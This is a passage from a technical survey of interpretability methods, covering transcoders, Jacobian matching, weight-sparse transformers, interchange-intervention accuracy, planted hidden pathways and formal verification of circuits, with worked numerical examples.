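Olah then made one list, p, account for 5% of the training data. It has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that activates on p and outputs p, although the target treats p like any other list. This happened because training penalizes active features, and reproducing p takes three ordinary features but only one special feature. In Olah's experiments, the product of the penalty's strength and the frequency of p determined whether such a feature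 appeared.

Here is a small version with lists of three numbers, so that p = (1, 1, 1), and with the special feature as the entire transcoder:

$$y = p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$$

The product p · x is the sum of the three inputs.

| Input | p · x − 2 | Transcoder's output | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
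| (1.1, 1, 1) | 1.1 | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) | (1.1, 1, 1) |

The transcoder is exactly right at p but wrongly returns zero at (1, 1, 0). It also responds wrongly to a small intervention at p. Raising the first input by 0.1 raises all three of its outputs, while in the target only the first output changes. Olah's trained transcoder still had ordinary features for inputs such as (1, 1, 0), so its errors on the training data were much smaller than this. But near p, each of its outputs too depended on inputs that should be irrelevant to it.

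### Jacobian matching

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of such responses. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j does. At p, the target and the small transcoder have the Jacobians

$$J_{\mathrm{target}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah proposes adding the difference between the two tables to the training objective:

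$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{target}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. Six entries differ by 1 in the example, so the penalty is 6. Computing whole Jacobians for a language model's layers would take an enormous amount of compute, but we can estimate the penalty with much less by multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector v and taking the squared length of the difference between the results. In the example, this difference is (v₂ + v₃, v₁ + v₃, v₁ + v₂), up to sign. If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length of this difference averages 6, which equals the penalty.

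Adding this penalty removed the special feature from Olah's toy transcoder, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly wrong. Olah presents the work as preliminary. One difficulty is that a transcoder can get around a penalty based on the size of activations by using a feature with large weights and a very negative bias. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.9) has a slope of 100 but an activation of only 0.1 at x = 1, so the penalty hardly affects it. Olah found that a penalty closer to a plain count of active features helps considerably.

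A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will contain a strong response for the active concept and weak ones for the others. A transcoder that copied the weak responses would reproduce interference that researchers would prefer to leave out.

Jacobians also describe only the effects of small changes. The function y = x has the same value and slope as |x| at x = 1, so it would pass the test there. But if an intervention sets x to −1, y = x returns −1 instead of 1. Interchange interventions often make changes this large, so matching Jacobians doesn't establish that two models respond to them in the same way.

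Transcoders for real language models do poorly even on small changes. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the layers they replace in Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from features that closely copied one of the model's own neurons, which scored about 0.3 by themselves, while the remaining features scored about 0.05. When they retrained transcoders from different random starting points, most of the features that reappeared were usually copies of neurons.

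It is unclear whether researchers need transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that keeping only the most active neurons gives a worse replacement model than using a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first, but after they trained a linear correction for the output of the neurons they had left out, their replacement matched the original model's predictions more closely than a transcoder did. It still reconstructed the layer's activations less accurately than the transcoder did, which suggests that some of what a transcoder captures has little effect on the model's predictions.

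In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues also trace circuits directly through neurons, and they find that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse-autoencoder features. Intervening on such a circuit changes the original model's units directly, so there is no need to translate from learned features. But neurons represent some specific concepts badly. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests on two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

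### Several steps rewritten as one

Letting features write to many layers can also hide real intermediate steps in the model's computation. If a model strengthens the same concept at several layers in a row, a cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole chain with one feature, which makes the graph much easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers when each transcoder is limited to one layer. The cross-layer transcoder doesn't show this interaction.

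*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates the problem in a network with a known algorithm. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and it reports whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer computes

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

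and its second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). The answer is yes when i is 1. A cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce both layers perfectly with no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features recognised whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly.

The consequence is easy to check in a hand-made transcoder. The answer is yes for four of the 16 possible inputs, so four features are enough to match the network on every input. One of them is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. If we run the network on that input and set e to zero, the second layer computes ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1), so i falls from 1 to 0. In the transcoder, i stays at 1 under the same intervention, because the feature that writes i reads the inputs and ignores e.

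The training objective encourages this. A feature that is already active can write to more layers without adding to the number of active features. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the length of what a feature writes, but it uses one combined length for all layers, so writing a vector of length 1 to each of four layers counts as length 2 instead of 4. Letting an early feature write the final result can therefore add less to the penalty than activating a new feature for the later step.

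The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two kinds also suggested different explanations of how Gemma-2 2B continues a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The single-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and its graph looked like a direct lookup of memorised text. The researchers concede that the lookup explanation could be correct.

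In an online discussion of the result, one reader said that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1. The hand-made version fails that test. For the input (2, −1, −1, −1), the network computes e = 2 and i = 1, but all four of its features stay at zero. One of the researchers welcomed the suggestion but argued that faithfulness requires more than good predictions. For example, if one program multiplies by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and both are always correct, testing their outputs can't distinguish them.

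The reader's standard is enough for someone who only wants to forecast outputs. But someone who plans to edit or monitor an intermediate step needs that step to appear in the simplified model, even if the shortcut gives the right output for every possible input. As a remedy, researchers have also proposed penalising what a feature writes to each layer separately. One person who tried a version of this on another model reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

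### Weight-sparse transformers

An alternative is to train a language model that is simple enough to study without replacing any of its layers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels, or coordinates, of the residual stream.

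They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. A circuit had to perform the task while every node outside it stayed at its average activation. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

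The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models.

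*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. But pruning could also produce circuits for nonsensical tasks. In one such task, the correct next word was "when" after a girl's name and "is" after a boy's, and a circuit of about 30 nodes was over 95% accurate. By comparison, a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Some nodes also changed function after pruning. One responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the unpruned model.

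Drori's clearest test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person, but the two people had opposite genders in all the sentences used for pruning. A circuit could therefore get the pronoun right either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Drori pruned the same model 100 times, and 77 runs reached the required performance. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right for 81% of such sentences. These circuits evidently followed a rule that the full model doesn't.

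Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Part of the problem may be that Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones. One reader suggested a stricter test, in which an opponent chooses which nodes outside the circuit to disable. A circuit that works only because its missing parts happen to cancel out would fail this test.

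*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found readable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the individual non-zero weights that matter most to a sparse model's predictions, compared with 0–3% in dense models. This supports the claim that sparse models are easier to read, but it doesn't show that a dense model works the same way.

### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

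Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before each attention layer and each feed-forward layer, a bridge translates between the two models' activations. It turns dense activations into sparse ones by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest values. A second linear map turns sparse activations back into dense ones.

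Training adds three goals to the usual one of predicting text. The first is that each half of every bridge translates activations accurately. The second is that a run that starts in the dense model and crosses into the sparse one gives the dense model's output, and the third is the same for a run that crosses the other way. Eight layers allow 2⁸ = 256 ways to mix the two models, but Gao and colleagues train only on runs with a single crossing. These goals constrain internal structure more than matching final outputs would, because each model has to continue correctly from the other's intermediate states. However, none of the goals involves comparing how the two models respond to interventions.

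To transfer an intervention from the sparse model to the dense one, Gao and colleagues choose a channel in the sparse circuit and measure how its activation differs between two versions of a prompt. They multiply this difference by the channel's row in the bridge and add the result to the dense model's activations. Suppose a channel is 1 after a double quotation mark and −1 after a single one, and its row is (0.3, −0.1, 0.5). Switching from double to single changes the channel by −2, so the dense activations change by (−0.6, 0.2, −1). They scale this change by a strength between 0 and 1 and correct for the different typical sizes of activations in the two models.

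Gao and colleagues report two such experiments, both on the same four-layer dense model. In the first, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and they changed the sparse channel that records the type of mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second, the prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. They moved a channel towards its value for "while True", which should be followed by a colon. The probability of a colon rose less steeply, and they interpret this as a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

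Both results show that a direction found in the sparse model can control the dense one as intended. They are weaker evidence that the two models share a mechanism, because Gao and colleagues chose the channels by hand, and because a direction can change a network's output without being part of its normal computation, as in the three-neuron example of the subspace illusion. A stricter test would intervene on many channels and compare the size of the effects in both models, layer by layer, as Ameisen and colleagues did for transcoders.

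This approach is hard to scale because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important behaviours in a leading model, such as deception or refusals.

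## For which inputs does the match hold?

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 80% can mean that any swap has about a one in five chance of failing, or that the simplified model is always right about most inputs and always wrong about the rest. Someone who plans to alter the network on a particular input needs to know which is true.

Suppose a network adds two digits, a and b. Neuron u holds a, and neuron v holds a copy of it. The later layers add b to u when b is 7 or less, and to v when b is 8 or 9. The simplified model stores a in one variable, aligned with u, and always adds b to it. Both models give the right sum for every input. The intervention then replaces u's value on a base input with its value on a source input that has a different a.

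| Base | a in the source | Network after the swap | Simplified model after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 4 | 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| a = 2, b = 9 | 6 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 6 + 9 = 15 |

The IIA is 100% on base inputs where b is 7 or less and 0% on the others, so it is 80% overall if all ten values of b are equally common. Breaking the results down by b shows this pattern and suggests a fix, which is to align the variable with both neurons.

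### Combining several algorithms

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation that scores 70% is mostly right or could still be completely misleading. The question arose from their work with a GPT-2 small model that adds three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4 the model stores each number separately, and by layer 11 only the total is left. No single order of addition fits the layers in between, and they concluded that a layer in this range represents different quantities for different inputs.

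A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own algorithm. For example, a model that computes x + y + z might add x and y first when x is at most 3, add y and z first when x is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once when x is larger. The input determines which intermediate variables are active, and the others hold a null value.

Adding all three numbers at once is the trivial algorithm. It matches perfectly in every layer because it makes no claim about intermediate steps. Assigning every input to it would give perfect faithfulness and explain nothing. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs assigned to some other algorithm the strength of the explanation, and they look for the greatest strength at a chosen level of faithfulness:

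1. For each candidate algorithm, they swap values between every pair of inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps match, ½ if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. For each candidate, they build a group of inputs, starting with those that score best, for as long as the group's average stays above the chosen level.
3. They keep the largest group, remove its inputs and repeat the process on the rest.
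4. Any leftover inputs go to the trivial algorithm.

In layer 7 of the addition model, combinations of algorithms explained more inputs than any single algorithm when the required faithfulness was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%.

The other task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". X and Y can each be true or false, each of three negations can be present or absent, and the connective can be "and" or "or", which makes 64 inputs. In layer 10, no single algorithm explained more than half of them with 100% faithfulness. One combination, in which the layer stores X itself for some inputs and X after any negation directly in front of it for others, explained 75%. Another explained 88%. But when the required faithfulness was only 80%, every candidate algorithm explained all 64 inputs by itself, so a score of 80% on this task is compatible with several accounts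 of what the layer stores.

We should expect some improvement from combining algorithms, because adding a candidate can never reduce the number of inputs explained under the best possible assignment. The procedure also tests swaps only between inputs in the same group, so it doesn't show what happens when the base and the source follow different algorithms. Finally, it produces a list of inputs but no rule for assigning new ones. That is enough for 64 inputs, but not for a language model, which has too many possible inputs to list.

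### Finding the boundary

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for such a rule. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, and they connect two inputs if swaps between them match in both directions. They then search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finding the largest group is infeasible in general, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds others one at a time. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

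Li, Tan and colleagues first tried sorting inputs on a GPT-2 small model trained to evaluate "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each o records whether two particular tokens are the same or different. The model was right 99.7% of the time. They started with a deliberately crude hypothesis, that some location in the network stores the final answer. At one location in layer 7, distributed alignment search (DAS) gave this hypothesis an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. Sorting the inputs produced two buckets, one where "o1 and o2" was always false and one where it was always true.

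The score would be this high if the location really stored o3. After a swap, the network would then combine the base's "o1 and o2" with the source's o3, whereas the hypothesis predicts the source's answer. The two results agree whenever both inputs have the same value for "o1 and o2", and otherwise only if the source's o3 is true. Each o is true half the time, so "o1 and o2" is true for a quarter of inputs, and two random inputs have the same value for it in 62.5% of cases. The expected IIA is therefore 62.5% plus half of 37.5%, or about 81%, close to the measured score.

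Li, Tan and colleagues then made "o1 and o2" a separate variable. DAS located it almost perfectly at a later position in the same layer and found a weaker trace of it in layer 5. When they sorted the inputs again using the weaker trace, the inputs separated by o1, which completed the algorithm. The near-perfect score for "o1 and o2" is evidence that the network does not instead compute "o1 or o3" and "o2 or o3" and combine them with "and", which would give the same answers. Both of those values are true whenever o3 is true, so a layer that stored only these values could not supply "o1 and o2".

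In a second experiment, each prompt to Gemma-2 2B contained ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the right sentence by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were connected. The well-explained bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three sentences or the last one. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by checking each position by hand. IIA was 90% on new prompts selected by a classifier that used position alone, and 98% when the classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder.

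A high score within a bucket can also be uninformative. Li, Tan and colleagues trained a version of DAS to change the language that Llama-3.1 8B associates with a city without changing other facts, such as its time zone. The IIA was only 14.3%, but about 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within a bucket of Spanish-speaking ones. If both cities are English-speaking, the swap isn't supposed to change the answer, so a swap that did nothing would also pass. Li, Tan and colleagues conclude that the method preserved the other facts only by losing most of the information about language.

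Most of their hypotheses have a single variable. They expect errors to accumulate when several variables interact, which would make large buckets harder to find.

### Inputs unlike the tests

Even a good classifier can show where the match holds only for the kind of input it was trained on. Bracket-matching experiments by Friedman and colleagues in 2023 were an early sign of this problem. Their simplified models matched the originals on familiar patterns but diverged from them on new ones. The researchers built these models by keeping only the directions along which the attention vectors varied most across 1,000 training sequences. Those directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's nesting depth was odd or even, which was usually enough for familiar patterns.

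Friedman and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the failure. The training sequences may not contain the features that matter on new patterns, in which case a more varied sample would help. Or the features may be present but weak, so a method that keeps only the largest variations would discard them even with a more varied sample.

They found the same problem in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on those words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable drop, perhaps because real code offers other clues to the correct bracket. All these experiments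 simplified one component at a time, and they warn that simplifying a whole circuit might have larger effects.

Later work examined whether the effects of interventions carry over to new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested, some models followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A few classified these strings by their first symbol alone, a rule they did not follow on familiar strings.

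Li, Kaufmann and colleagues also disabled attention heads, and found that the effect on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with the effect on unfamiliar ones. A simplified model could therefore predict the results of an intervention correctly on every familiar input and be wrong about the same intervention on unfamiliar ones. They did not swap values between inputs, and the effects of swaps might carry over better from familiar to unfamiliar strings.

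The heads' attention patterns on familiar strings were more informative. Models in which some head's attention tracked violations of proper nesting usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. Yet the disabling experiments showed that some of these heads made the model less likely to follow the rule, so a pattern can help predict behaviour without causing it. Finding such a correlation takes a large population of similar models, which nobody has for a leading language model. The swap-based method of Huang and colleagues predicts whether answers to altered questions will be right, and it needs only the model being studied.

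### Activations that no input produces

Even when both inputs are familiar, a swap can put the network in a state it never normally reaches, and Grant and colleagues show that this is almost unavoidable. If exchanging coordinates between two normal states always gave another normal state, then every combination of the values that the coordinates take individually would have to be normal, because one could build it one swap at a time. So if the normal states form a convex region, some swaps will leave it unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

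Leaving the normal region is harmless if the later computation ignores the difference. If the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons, it responds to (5, 2) exactly as it does to (3, 4), even if no input ever produces (5, 2). In general, a change δ has no effect on a layer with weights W if

$$W\delta = 0, \quad\text{since then}\quad W(h+\delta) = Wh$$

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made. The same change would distort an account of what each of the two neurons contributes separately.

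The change is misleading if it produces the expected answer through a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs of the relevant kind. In their example, four activations feed three units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network outputs A if the units' total is above zero and B otherwise. The intervention takes a class B state and adds the difference between the two classes' average activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

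| State | Activations | u1 | u2 | u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Class A, second input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Class B, first input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Class B, second input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Class B, first input, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Class B, second input, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

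Both alterations change the network's answer to A. The first does so entirely through u3, which no normal input activates, so we can't learn from it how the network normally recognises class A. The second does so through u1, which the network normally uses for class A.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues penalise swapped states h′ that are far from h̄, the average of normal states with the same values of the algorithm's variables. The penalty is

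$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h' - \bar h\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h', \bar h)$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small amount of this penalty brought swapped states closer to normal ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In an artificial task, the distance between swapped and normal states accounted for 73% of the variation in how well 30 learned maps worked on unfamiliar classes.

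But an average of normal states may not be normal. In the example above, the average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero there, so the network outputs B. The penalty would pull swapped states towards a point that the network doesn't classify as A. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller departures don't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

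### Planted pathways

Testing possible methods requires knowing which swaps succeed for the wrong reason. To make this known, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers don't change. If a swap produces the expected answer only while the planted pathway is switched on, it has succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

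Liu and Chen found that distance to the nearest normal state was a poor way to identify the misleading successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", its AUC-ROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Misleading swaps were, if anything, closer to normal states than genuine ones. This is a problem for any remedy that works only by reducing the distance at the point of the swap.

Their own test instead reruns the model after the swap with each neuron in the later layers confined to the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer. It then measures how much the logit difference falls, as a fraction of the typical difference in normal runs. If the difference after a swap is 3, confining the neurons reduces it to 0.6, and the typical difference is 4, the score is (3 − 0.6)/4 = 0.6.

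This test separated misleading successes from genuine ones with an AUC-ROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed some neurons outside their normal ranges. This is partly a result of the test's design, because for one type of pathway, confining the neurons to their normal ranges is nearly the same as switching the pathway off. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC-ROC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version, which also compares combinations of activations with those in similar normal runs, reached 0.73 to 0.85 in some of these cases but stayed close to chance in others.

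Training an alignment map makes the problem worse, because training favours any map that produces the right answer, however it does so. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2 small, penalising unusual activity in the later layers reduced the share from nearly all to under 5%.

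Researchers dispute how often this happens in ordinary models. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the subspace illusion resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, and that Makelov and colleagues' definition includes even some intuitive, desirable explanations as illusions. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on neurons outside their normal ranges, which gives some support to the view that such illusions are rare.

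An unmodified seven-billion-weight Qwen model gave a different result. Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal and trained it to switch verbs between singular and plural. DAS still often succeeded, and about 30% of those successes depended on out-of-range activity in later layers. Ordinary DAS isn't restricted this way, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how often it would go wrong. The low rates for GPT-2 and Pythia are also uncertain, because the check can miss a pathway that keeps every neuron within its normal range.

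## Can the match be proved?

A high score on sampled swaps leaves open what happens on the swaps nobody drew. A proof can cover every case in a stated range, but its value depends on what it proves. Take a network with one input, x, between 0 and 1. Two neurons, u and w, each copy x. A third neuron computes v = ReLU(u − w), which is zero for every input, and the output is u + 10v. A proposed circuit keeps only u and the output, and holds w and v at fixed values. One might try to prove any of three things about it:

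- **Equal outputs.** The circuit gives the network's output for every x in the range. This is true with v fixed at zero, since both return x.
- **Stable outputs under patches.** The output for x stays the same when w and v take the values they have on any other input. This is also true, because v is zero on all of them.
- **Agreement under paired interventions.** Setting u to the same value in both models has the same effect. This is false. If we take u from a run on x = 1 and put it into a run on x = 0, the network outputs 1 + 10 = 11 and the circuit outputs 1.

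The commuting condition requires the original and simplified networks to agree under paired interventions. Researchers can prove that it holds in a few special cases, such as when the network is small enough to try every swap, when it was compiled from a program, or when the pruned layer feeds the logits directly, in which case the error doesn't depend on the swap. For ordinary trained networks, most existing tools target equal outputs or stability under patches instead.

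### Equivalence checkers

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, and determines whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output. If none does, the result covers even the infinitely many inputs that nobody has tested. For ReLU networks the problem can be solved exactly, but it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Modern verifiers start by computing rough limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. If the limits on the output are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a certain neuron being on or off, and recomputes the limits for each case.

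A verifier can check whether a compressed network still has a desired property. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses work from verifying the original network. A verifier can prove that a forbidden output is impossible by showing that a set of constraints is contradictory, and a small subset of them is often enough for the contradiction. The method uses these subsets to guide verification of the quantised or pruned network, on the expectation that much of the original structure survives. If the original had a counterexample, the method first looks for a similar one in the compressed network. Verifying a shared property doesn't prove that the networks match, because they can both have it and still give different outputs on every input.

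Differential verification tools compare two networks directly. *SimCert* (2026), which develops probabilistic certificates that a compressed network behaves like the original, explains that these tools can check most quantised networks because quantisation leaves the architecture unchanged. Pruning often changes the architecture, which existing tools apparently don't support yet. Even where these tools work, comparing outputs covers only interventions on the input.

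### Network and circuit in one query

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits. They treat the network and a copy of it as one larger network. In the copy, every component outside the circuit has a fixed value. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier determines whether their outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ.

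The two halves need to share an input because bounding them separately can overstate how much they differ. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1, and the circuit keeps only the first term. Bounded separately, the network's output lies between 0 and 1.1 and the circuit's between 0 and 1, which guarantees only that they differ by at most 1.1. With a shared input, the first terms cancel and the difference is at most 0.1. If the tolerance is 0.05, a test on the samples 0.2 and 0.6 passes, but the verifier finds that the circuit fails whenever x is above 0.75.

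A circuit is *input-robust* if

$$|f_C(z;\,a) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

where f_G is the network's output, f_C is the circuit's, a is the list of fixed values outside the circuit, and Z is the region. In the experiments, Z contains every image that differs from one of three chosen images by at most ε in each pixel. The outside components are set to zero.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and go through its components from the last layer to the first. They remove a component if the verifier proves that the rest still satisfies the condition. For comparison, they run the same search but check only the three images themselves. They use the verifier to test whether these circuits also hold across the region.

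| Task | Components | Size, sampled | Held across region, sampled | Time, sampled | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

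All the verified circuits hold across the region, which is no surprise, since the search removes a component only after a successful proof. The more informative result is how often the sampled circuits fail. On CIFAR-10, more than half of them break somewhere in a region whose images look almost identical to the originals. The verified circuits are only slightly larger, but each takes about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second. (The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.)

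These are small vision models. The MNIST network has 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters. In the other three, the components are convolutional filters, each of which scans the image for one pattern. Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but that transformers remain a major challenge.

On the three classification tasks, the circuit could also give a different answer from the original network without violating the guarantee, which covers only the logit of the correct class. That logit may be off by as much as 2 on CIFAR-10, and the other logits are unconstrained. In a further MNIST experiment, Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up by half its original margin, and 73% of the sampled circuits met this requirement.

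The verified circuits were larger when the match had to hold over a larger region of inputs. They averaged 14.5 neurons when each MNIST pixel could change by 0.005, and 28.8 of the 31 neurons when it could change by 0.05. None of the sampled circuits held over the larger region. Some of the growth may come from the verifier's time limit, because the search keeps any component that it can't prove removable.

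### Patches from nearby inputs

Setting the outside components to zero is an arbitrary choice, so Hadad and colleagues define a second guarantee. A circuit is *patching-robust* if

$$|f_C(x;\,a(z)) - f_G(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

where a(z) lists the values that the outside components take when the full network runs on z. The two halves now receive different inputs. The circuit runs on a fixed image x while the full network runs on z, and extra connections carry the outside components' values from the network to the circuit. The verifier considers every z in the region at once.

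On CIFAR-10, circuits found by setting outside components to zero met this condition in 46.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for circuits found with average activations. These figures exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier timed out. The verified circuits took about 90 minutes each and kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplify the network. On MNIST, the verified circuits were smaller than the others, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 and 19.2.

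Verified circuits can be small because patches from nearby images change a component's value only slightly. If z could only be x itself, each patch would restore the value the component already had, and even an empty circuit would pass. The condition becomes harder to meet as the region grows. The verified MNIST circuits grew from 11.3 neurons to 23.2 when the permitted pixel change rose from 0.005 to 0.05. An interchange intervention usually takes its values from an unrelated source image, which is a much larger change.

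Patching-robustness also covers only components outside the circuit. Neither definition involves a swap inside it, so the circuit that keeps u would pass both with a tolerance of zero. One could extend the method by running another copy of the network on a source input and swapping the same value from that copy into both the network and the circuit. But a circuit of 19 filters would need 524,287 queries if each set of swapped components had its own query.

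### When adding a component breaks a circuit

A faithful circuit can become unfaithful when it gains components. Hadad and colleagues show this with a network whose neurons, for x between 0 and 1, compute v1 = ReLU(x), v2 = ReLU(x) and v3 = x. Its output is v1 − v2 + v3, which equals x.

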